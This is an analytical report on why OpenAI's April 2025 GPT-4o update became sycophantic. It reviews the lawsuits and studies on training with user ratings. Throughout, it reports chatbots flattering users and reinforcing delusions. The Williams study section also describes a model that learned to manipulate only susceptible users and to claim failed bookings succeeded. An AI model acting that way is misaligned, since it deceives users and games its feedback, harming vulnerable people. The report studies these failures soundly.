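Limiting the weight of feedback should reduce flattery but may not remove it. In the invented example above, cutting the training pressure from 20 to 5 lowers the share of flattering answers from 93% to 41%, still about twice the starting share. Expert review could offset the remaining increase if it counts towards the training score. To cancel the flattering answer's lead of 0.20, experts would have to favour the candid answer by at least 0.20 after weighting. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction, which penalises agreement just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Whether OpenAI's balance achieves this depends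 on the weights it gives to users and experts, which it has not published.

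## Lawsuits and state investigations

A court can order OpenAI to hand over the test results and messages that reporters could only ask employees to describe. But the complaint that opens a lawsuit contains one side's claims, and plaintiffs usually write it before seeing any of the company's files. The complaints against OpenAI make sweeping claims about engagement, few of which concern the April update.

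### The cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o in 2024 to compete with Google (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In October their law firm, Edelson PC, amended the complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, to add the claim that OpenAI had loosened its rules on suicide to increase engagement. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that this was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

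Seven more suits followed in November 2025, including the Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in Los Angeles and *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in San Francisco. In early 2026, California's courts consolidated 13 cases, which lets one judge handle the questions they share but doesn't decide any of the cases.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. By then there were also dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

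### Which release the plaintiffs blame

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began rolling out the April update, so he could not have used it. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, and in his last two weeks he was probably using GG, the March version that OpenAI later restored. If his parents are right that ChatGPT validated his most harmful thoughts, versions before the April update did so, which would be evidence of a longer-standing problem but not of what changed in April.

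The Raines blame the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and two changes to OpenAI's behaviour guidelines. They say Altman moved the launch to 13 May, the day before a Google event, which cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and that he personally overruled staff who asked for more time. The override claim about April 2025 is similar in that staff had doubts and OpenAI released the model anyway. But the alleged reason in 2024 was to launch before Google, while in 2025 it was that the model had tested well. A company can rush a launch to beat a competitor without considering engagement metrics, such as how often users return.

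Florida's lawsuit repeats the accusation about the 2024 launch and also cites the shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had consulted ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, dates the attack to 17 April 2025, a week before the rollout began, so the April update cannot have played a part in that case either.

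Florida describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that this conversation took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so Brooks was using a different version throughout. According to Florida's complaint, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Serious flattery therefore seems not to have been confined to the version OpenAI withdrew.

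Florida comes closest to addressing the April update by describing sycophancy as a feature "rolled out in 2025". But it does not mention that OpenAI withdrew a version, and it later treats heightened sycophancy as a default of GPT-4o in general. Two private suits from June 2026, both from Tech Justice Law Project, also challenge the model's general design. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement", and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the company designed it to keep users "hooked".

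The eight states sued over ChatGPT as a whole. Arizona accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make the chatbot "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", as quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The accusation of concealment fits the April update poorly, because OpenAI publicly admitted within a week that the version was sycophantic. It is more plausible for versions that flattered people less obviously and that OpenAI never warned them about.

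### The same admission in several complaints

OpenAI admitted in its first postmortem that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The Raines, Lines and Florida all quote this admission. OpenAI was describing the April update, but the plaintiffs apply its words to GPT-4o generally. Florida even applies them to the model Adam Raine used, although he died more than two weeks before OpenAI published them.

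The plaintiffs could reply that OpenAI had trained earlier versions in much the same way, and The Wall Street Journal's reporting gives this some support, but they would need evidence about those versions. However many complaints quote OpenAI's admission, it is one statement about one update, and in it OpenAI blamed short-term feedback rather than a wish to keep people talking.

Florida's complaint also describes the "squeezed" safety testing of 2024 in almost the same words as the Raines' complaint, so the two should count as one source for that allegation.

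Florida claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has not witnessed. The Raines use the same phrase for everything beyond their own experience. They also sue ten unnamed employees whom they accuse of authorising the rushed launch or putting engagement ahead of suicide prevention. They say they will add the names once they learn them, which suggests that they had no witness to those decisions when they filed.

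### Evidence about OpenAI's motives

The Raines' main evidence of an engagement motive is a change in OpenAI's written rules. From July 2022, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted self-harm. On 8 May 2024, OpenAI replaced this requirement with an instruction to give such users "a space" to "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". The new rules also prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead instructed the model to take extra care with the subject.

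These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI changed. A plaintiffs' summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), calls the changes "bombshell evidence" that OpenAI twice removed safeguards to increase engagement. But the quoted rules don't give that reason. OpenAI may instead have thought that listening was safer, because someone who mentions suicide and gets a flat refusal may feel rejected. It may have been badly wrong about this without having any interest in session length. Futurism asked the company why it had made the changes and received a statement that expressed sympathy for the family and listed current safeguards.

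The Raines also point out that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. But his distress was growing over the same months, and one person's history isn't enough to separate the two causes. It is also uncertain how much the new wording affected the model, because OpenAI's models don't always follow the Model Spec. After the April update, for example, the model flattered users even though this violated the Spec.

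The Raines also infer from the conversations themselves that OpenAI had optimised the model for engagement. When Adam talked about suicide, ChatGPT often added offers such as "I'm here if you want to talk more." The chat logs are first-hand evidence of what the model wrote, more direct than anything in the newspaper accounts of April, but they are much weaker evidence of why it wrote that way. A model might learn the same phrases from thumbs-up ratings, because people like them, or from example answers by writers who wanted it to sound kind.

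Florida does cite internal documents and sworn testimony, most of it from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company. None of it concerns the April update:

- In 2017, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked in his diary, "Financially what will take me to $1B?"
- Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, wrote memos to the board about Altman's honesty before it dismissed him in November 2023.
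- Tasha McCauley, a former board member, testified about a "toxic culture of lying" by that time.
- Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, told the board that the company was putting "the product and revenue above all else".

Leike's email is the most relevant of these to the growth claim, because he was describing priorities and not anyone's character. Florida took it from a New Yorker article published in April 2026. But Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, so he wrote it at least 11 months before the April 2025 update, and "product and revenue" could refer to almost anything the company sold.

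Florida also alleges, without citing a source, that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. If he has done the same for model updates, that might answer who approved HH, which the Times left open.

The Raines offer better evidence for the explanation that OpenAI tested the wrong things. They cite the System Card for GPT-5, a safety report from August 2025, which found that GPT-4o responded safely to requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time when tested with a single prompt, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single prompts. If so, OpenAI could have missed failures that developed over a conversation, where a habit of agreeing with the user would do most harm. A company could make that mistake whether or not it cared about engagement.

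### Time spent and paid subscriptions

The plaintiffs mostly use "engagement" to mean long conversations. The Raines say OpenAI designed GPT-4o to "maximize session duration", and Arizona says ChatGPT draws people in to maximise the time they spend on it. But the best evidence about the April decision concerns return visits, and OpenAI specifically denies that it aims for time spent. The plaintiffs' version of the engagement explanation is therefore the one with the least evidence about April.

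Florida argues that affirmation keeps people talking, which gives OpenAI more training data, pushes users towards more expensive subscriptions and raises the company's market value. OpenAI's usual reply is that subscribers pay a fixed price, so extra use only adds to its costs. That reply applies to people who already subscribe, but free users get limited access, so someone who is enjoying a long conversation may pay to continue it. Florida says Brooks upgraded immediately after ChatGPT told him that his theory required a paid plan. His upgrade shows that this can happen, but not that OpenAI trained the model to make it happen.

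OpenAI responded to the eight states by saying that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average can be this low even if a small group uses it very heavily. The Raines say Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT that much and the rest used it for ten minutes, the average would still be only about 14 minutes. OpenAI's figure also doesn't cover adults or return visits.

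OpenAI's other published answers are about how it protects users now. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry". In response to Florida's suit, it said in part that it was "committed to getting this right", according to Benzinga. These answers don't help explain how OpenAI chose a model in April 2025, though they may matter a great deal to a judge deciding what it should change.

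### What a court would have to decide

No court had tested the eight states' allegations when Geo News published *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the day after the states sued. The engagement claims in the other complaints are also allegations, and filing or consolidating a case does not make them more likely to be true.

Even a ruling against OpenAI might leave the company's motives unresolved. The eight states rely on consumer-protection law to accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and they also call the chatbot a public nuisance. Florida, whose law forbids unfair or deceptive practices, complains among other things that ChatGPT has features which "promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". A judge could agree that the features have this effect without deciding whether OpenAI intended it. Similarly, a jury considering the Raines' claims of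 defective design could find the product dangerous whatever its makers intended.

OpenAI could also settle. Levy reports that in August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. A settlement can change a product and compensate people without a finding on the disputed facts.

### The June 2026 subpoena

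Less than two weeks after Florida sued OpenAI, a coalition of state attorneys general was already investigating the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported on 13 June that the coalition had requested information on a wide range of topics and that OpenAI said it was cooperating. Parham's *42 State Attorneys General Launch Coordinated Probe Into OpenAI* says that attorneys general from 42 states served a subpoena for records on model sycophancy, child safety and health data. The subpoena reportedly also covers user engagement and retention.

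A request for records isn't evidence of what the records contain. It does show that investigators want to look at sycophancy and return visits together, which is what the selection claim requires. If OpenAI still has its files on the April update, four kinds would be especially useful:

| Record | Would support the engagement explanation if | Would count against it if |
|---|---|---|
| A/B results for all the final candidates | HH led the runner-up clearly on return visits and barely on anything else | HH's lead on return visits was negligible |
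| Messages and notes from the launch decision | Managers cited return visits when they set aside the testers' concerns | Managers cited only test scores and users' ratings |
| Training settings for GG and HH, with the reasons for each change | Engineers gave user feedback more weight because it had raised daily use | Engineers added the thumbs signal to catch bad answers |
| Targets for the teams that approved updates | Those teams had to raise return rates that spring | Those teams answered only for quality and safety |

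The messages would be the most valuable because they may show what managers cared about, while test results show only what managers could have known. The messages could still be incomplete, since people often settle things in conversation, and someone who wanted higher usage might write only that "users love it".

The public may also never see the records. Investigators can keep what they collect confidential, and it often becomes public only when a state quotes it in a complaint or a lawyer shows it to a jury. In May 2026, for example, lawyers in the Musk case made Brockman read parts of his diary aloud in court.

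## Experiments on whether approval and return signals produce sycophancy

Researchers can use other models and other users to test whether rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings tends to make it sycophantic, and whether flattered users come back more often. OpenAI's files could show how the company trained and chose the April update, but not whether either effect occurs generally. Researchers have learned far more about approval than about return visits.

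### What people reward when they choose an answer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its models. In each pair, a person had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being picked. On new pairs, the regression predicted the person's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large preference model.

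Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so agreement could shift an even contest to about 56 to 44 at most. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score gap of about 0.24. In the earlier invented example, a gap of 0.20 was enough for hard training to produce near-constant flattery, so real preferences may be strong enough to have the same effect.

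*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) complicates this result. It covers the same Anthropic data and two other datasets, including Chatbot Arena votes from the site that became LM Arena. Its grading also took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

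A model that calls a sensible plan sensible is right. Training on choices that favor such answers teaches a model to validate people who deserve it. Whether it also validates people who don't depends on how well the preference model can tell the two groups apart. Because the datasets differ, none of them can substitute for data on the choices that ChatGPT's users made.

### From slight preferences to a sycophantic model

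Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when a preference model guides a chatbot. They used the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot released in 2023, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the preference model picks one, while the chatbot itself stays the same.

Using a preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the chatbot less likely to adopt the user's wrong beliefs or repeat the user's mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback to whether users liked a piece of work. The two tests started from different versions of the chatbot, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, using a preference model that sometimes favours sycophancy doesn't make every kind of sycophancy worse.

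In another test, the researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The preference model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts and the corrections explained nothing. When the corrections explained the error, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. A preference model can reward a well-written falsehood, but a developer could reduce the problem by producing better-written corrections.

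Sharma and colleagues also noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose developers have published the whole training process, and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and in fine-tuning on example answers. It also argues that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers to users, although developers benefit when sycophantic models increase engagement.

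This is the most direct challenge to the claim that training on approval causes sycophancy. It applies less well to the April update, where the question is why one version was so much more sycophantic than the last. A tendency that comes from pre-training would probably have been present in March too. Fine-tuning is a more plausible cause, since OpenAI could have changed the example answers between the two versions, but it hasn't said that it did. The published training processes may also have lacked anything like the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

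*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) provides another reason to be cautious about applying the result to OpenAI. It reports that researchers found sycophancy in pre-trained models some years ago, but a later check did not reproduce the finding on OpenAI's pre-trained models. Those models are much older than the April update, so this is only a hint that OpenAI's post-training matters more than other developers'.

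Developers may also struggle to find the cause of sycophancy by reading their training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of answers from two "teacher" models. Agreement was rare and slightly less common in the chosen answers (5.93%) than in the rejected ones (6.41%). When only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. The trained model still became sycophantic, apparently because of faint patterns across many examples. OpenAI's engineers could therefore have inspected a sample of their data, found little flattery in it and still trained a sycophantic model. But the experiment used no user ratings, so it is weak evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

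### Thumbs ratings from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a setup closer to OpenAI's thumbs-based reward. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, answer users simulated by other language models, then trained it on those users' ratings. They used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. They repeated the process over several rounds, collecting new ratings each time.

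The model faced four kinds of conversation:

- users who wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use
- users who asked political questions that revealed their own views
- users who were unsure whether to try something harmful
- users who wanted to book a ticket through a tool that, unknown to them, had failed

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, played down risks and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

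In these runs, the researchers designed every simulated user to reward the bad behaviour. The runs showed that a model will learn to exploit a weakness in the ratings it is trained on, but not how many real users have that weakness. The researchers then repeated the first setting with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from details about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Two percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would be 10 million people, but the researchers chose the 2% figure themselves and did not estimate it from real users.

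The April update instead praised people indiscriminately, including one who had asked about an obviously silly business plan. If the thumbs signal caused this, it probably taught the model that praise gets a thumbs-up from most people. Targeted flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Williams and colleagues mention ChatGPT's memory as one way a model could learn to treat particular users differently, and OpenAI's April changes included memory.

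Standard tests for sycophancy may miss such effects. The researchers ran two tests from Sharma and colleagues on their trained models and often found no change, even when every simulated user had rewarded the bad behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. The tests would probably still have detected flattery as crude as that of the April update.

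Williams and colleagues think users' ratings are riskier than those of paid annotators because users reveal their opinions and hopes in the conversation, whereas a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. This supports John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy arises when the person who asks also judges the answer.

### Love reactions in a live product

Meta tried a similar method on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart, then used its scores alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, much as OpenAI combined its thumbs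 signal with others.

Researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

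The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million prompts to about 1,280. The smaller increase is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many.

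The more heavily weighted version became noticeably more positive and "bubbly", and it gained the most hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version. It also sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and the reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts. Lambert suspected this kind of exploitation in the April update, and here it happened in a real product at a fairly modest weight.

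This is the best evidence that a signal much like OpenAI's can change a chatbot's personality within one training run and make its answers less helpful. It also shows that the signal's weight matters, since the moderate version avoided the repeated goodbyes. However, the researchers did not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful model does not necessarily agree with people who are wrong.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that approval explains everything about HH. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations, whereas HH, according to the New York Times, pushed too hard to keep them going. People may use thumbs ratings differently from hearts, so OpenAI's signal could have trained HH to prolong conversations, but rewarding approval doesn't necessarily make a chatbot try to hold people's attention.

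Han and colleagues found a link between approval and return visits. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. A similar difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations compare different people and control for first-day usage, but they could arise because people who already like the product are more likely both to click hearts and to return.

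Even if the link between hearts and returning were causal, the more heavily weighted model would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, because it raised the share of hearts by just 0.028 percentage points. The researchers' A/B results show only that people gave more hearts. The real effect on returning could be larger than this estimate, since most people who enjoy a warmer tone never click anything. It could also be negative, since the researchers warn that tricks for winning hearts may not help long-term engagement.

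### Training that raises return rates

The clearest evidence that training signals can raise return rates comes from Chai, an app where people chat with characters for fun. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues had a chatbot write four replies to each message and send the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared three reward models with no reward model, using a group of at least 10,000 new users for each, and counted how many returned on the 30th day.

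| The reward model favoured replies after which users would | Conversation length | Return on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10% of users had come back without a reward model, 13% would have come back in the best case. The margins of error on the return figures are about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

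Asking for a different reply rejects an answer, much as a thumbs-down does. Optimizing replies to avoid rejection barely lengthened conversations, but it increased return visits far more than optimizing for long conversations did. A company could therefore raise its return rate by training only on approval. The result also supports OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return, but not its view that people return because a product is useful.

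Irvine and colleagues did not measure flattery. Their chatbot was weak compared with GPT-4o, and people may have come back because its replies made more sense. Parts of the paper are also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some figures. Its results on whether users returned are clear enough, but they come from an entertainment app and may tell us little about people who want help with practical tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet.

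Approval and engagement can also move in opposite directions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot optimised for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its 12th version won 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model, yet engagement fell. The developers concluded that they had overfitted the reward model and set a ceiling of 65% for later versions. HH did well on both preference and return during its A/B test, so either its flattery didn't put people off in that time or its other improvements made up for it.

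Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) directly compare return and agreement in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, a paper on Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do next, such as agree with the chatbot, complain or return within some number of days. They then used different combinations of these predictions to choose replies in simulated conversations, and a separate model estimated whether the user would return.

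Choosing replies by predicted return raised the estimated return rate by only 0.78 percentage points, less than half the gain from a mix of 26 signals, and left users' agreement with the chatbot almost unchanged. A single reply has very little effect on whether someone returns days later, so predicted return barely differed between good and bad replies. Choosing replies only to win the user's agreement achieved 95% of the mix's gain. The researchers regard this as sycophancy, and point out that users also wrote shorter messages under such policies, and so disclosed less.

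That result suggests agreeable versions of a chatbot may do well in a test of return rates even if nobody trained them for it, as the selection claim requires. It also suggests return visits would have been a poor reward signal for producing the flattery. But "agreement" here means users agreed with the chatbot, which they may do because it flattered them or because it understood their problem. The conversations and return rates were also simulated, although the simulation predicted the right direction in 86% of the comparisons where it and earlier live tests both showed a significant change.

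One result in the study shows that a higher return rate is not proof of a more agreeable model. When the researchers trained a model on the 26-signal mix, simulated users often agreed with it less than before, yet their estimated return rate rose. Zhu and colleagues report that a model trained this way also improved long-term retention in a live A/B test. They can't tell whether less agreement meant less sycophancy or a weaker bond with the user.

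### Whether flattered people come back

None of these experiments gave people both a sycophantic chatbot and a candid one and tracked which they returned to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, where 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was randomly set to take the view that the person's actions were justified or that they were not.

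People who had talked to the affirming model rated its answers 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Another 804 people, who read a scenario and a single reply, responded similarly. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. Affirmation again made people surer that they were in the right, whether they thought the advice came from a person or an AI.

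The paper in *Science* concludes that sycophancy "drives engagement". That goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers asked people whether they would return and didn't observe whether they did. People can easily say yes on a survey without meaning it, and those who mean it may forget, find another chatbot or have no further conflicts to discuss.

The comparison also probably overstates the appeal of flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers told the other model to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would want to use such a model again. A fair comparison for the April update would be a model that gives honest feedback, including praise when it is deserved.

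The flattery in the experiments was also milder than the April update at its worst. Many participants described the affirming model as "objective" or "fair", which would not have fit the update's most blatant replies. The experiments are therefore better evidence about subtle flattery that people don't recognise. Their results may apply to most of the update's conversations if it was usually subtler than the examples people posted, but may not apply at all if it was usually that blatant.

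*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for longer, assigning 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI were to complete 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks. About 16% of them dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between conditions.

This is a null result on something close to return behaviour, but it is weak evidence. The researchers had scheduled the sessions, so completing them isn't the same as choosing to open an app. The study was also too small to detect the differences a company cares about. If the four groups were equal in size, dropout rates in two of them would have had to differ by more than five percentage points to be statistically significant. In the invented A/B test described earlier, a difference of 0.6 points amounted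 to millions of daily visits.

Evidence on time spent is more suggestive but even harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. Conversations tended to continue for longer after a chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas. This flattery may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted more of it.

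### How far this applies to the April update

The experiments each supply a different part of the link from a training signal to flattery, and from flattery to return visits:

| Study | Signal or treatment | People involved | Sycophancy measured | Return measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Thumbs ratings | Simulated | Yes | No |
| Han and colleagues | Love reactions | Real | No, only tone | Only as a correlation |
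| Irvine and colleagues | Continued chat, no retry | Real | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Predicted user behaviour | Simulated, then real | Indirectly | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructions to affirm or condemn | Real | Set by instruction | Only as an intention |

The experimental evidence is strongest for approval signals. In simulation, ratings can teach a model to flatter, and in a live product they made a model gushing and less helpful. OpenAI's thumbs signal therefore quite plausibly contributed to the flattery in the April update, especially if the company gave it too much weight, but we can't tell from these experiments how much.

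The evidence that flattery increases return visits is weaker. People say they would return to a model that takes their side, and simulated conversations suggest the same, but no study here shows that flattery raised the return rate of a real general-purpose assistant. If it does, HH could have done better in OpenAI's A/B test because of its flattery. The experiments make flattery a credible explanation for some of HH's higher return rate, but not the only one.

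OpenAI could get most of the missing evidence by retraining the March version with and without the thumbs-based reward and giving each version to a random group of users for several months. The experiment would show what the reward does to a model and its users, but not why managers approved HH despite their testers' doubts.

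## What earlier and later ChatGPT models show

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored the March version, GG, which it described as "more balanced". But Sam Altman had already complained that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. If GG was already sycophantic, nothing OpenAI added in April can fully explain the problem.

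### Whether GG was already sycophantic

Altman's post is good evidence because he was admitting a fault in a version OpenAI was about to restore. He didn't name the versions, but OpenAI had released only five major personality updates since May 2024, so "the last couple" almost certainly meant GG and HH. The newspapers add less than they seem to, because the Times reporters appear to rely on Altman's post for their account of GG, and the Journal's statement in To Vima that the restored model "remained sycophantic" is unsourced.

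Some signs of trouble are older than the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". GG came out on 27 March, so some of the writers had been using an even older version unless nearly all the emails arrived in the last five days of the month. The emails don't measure how common the behaviour was, though, and a product that gains users quickly will also receive more unusual emails.

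Steven Adler found that ChatGPT flattered Allan Brooks in 91% of its messages. This is the closest thing to a published measurement of the restored version, but it covers only one user. Flattery can also increase over a conversation that lasts for weeks, because the model's earlier praise influences its later answers.

Adler also ran his own tests after the rollback to see whether ChatGPT was fixed. In his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "We're a long way from making AI behave." Weird results aren't necessarily sycophantic, so his verdict is better evidence that OpenAI lacked control over the model than that GG was as bad as HH.

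Anyone who tested ChatGPT in May 2025 was using a slightly different product from the one people had used in March. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o, says the company had adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. If that version still flattered people under the new prompt, it had probably flattered them at least as much under the old one. If it didn't, the new prompt might be part of the reason.

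### Benchmarks of GPT-4o

The best evidence would come from giving GG, HH and an earlier version the same prompts. Outsiders had only about four days to test HH, but GG was available for longer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered GG to software developers from 27 March under the label "chatgpt-4o-latest". OpenAI could move that label to a newer version, as the name suggests, so a benchmark score for "GPT-4o" is evidence about GG only if the testers recorded which version they used.

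Sam Paech's benchmark Spiral-Bench measures how far models reinforce delusional thinking. Paech called GPT-4o a "glazer", slang for a flatterer, and The Decoder quotes one of its replies: "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." GPT-4o still scored better than Claude 4 Sonnet, whose developer, Anthropic, had been testing for sycophancy since 2022. GPT-5 had the best score, with 87 points.

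In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using both the ChatGPT interface and the API, which lets developers send prompts directly to a model. In the interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. But the same models behaved very differently through the API, which researchers usually use for automated tests, so a benchmark of chatgpt-4o-latest could misrepresent what ordinary users experienced in March. The study is also small, with only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface if the researchers divided them equally. Because it includes GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, its GPT-4o results date from that month or later.

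It is also hard to treat a version's sycophancy as one quantity. *Syco-bench* tests separately whether a model sides with the user over a friend, copies the user's position, favours an idea because it is the user's, or plays along with delusional statements. Models' scores on the four tests are only weakly related. GG could therefore have been much better than HH at withholding praise but no better at resisting a delusion, in which case OpenAI's description of it as "more balanced" and the newspapers' description of it as "sycophantic" would both be correct.

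### A tendency older than April

Suppose 10% of answers from an early 2025 version contained unearned praise, compared with 25% for GG and 60% for HH. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI has published none.) The April changes would have to explain the 35-percentage-point rise from GG to HH, but they couldn't explain the 25% already present in GG, which would need a cause that was at work by March.

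This counts against explanations that blame only the new thumbs-based reward or only the April A/B test. It counts less against the account in OpenAI's second postmortem, where the company implied that the tendency was older but didn't explain it.

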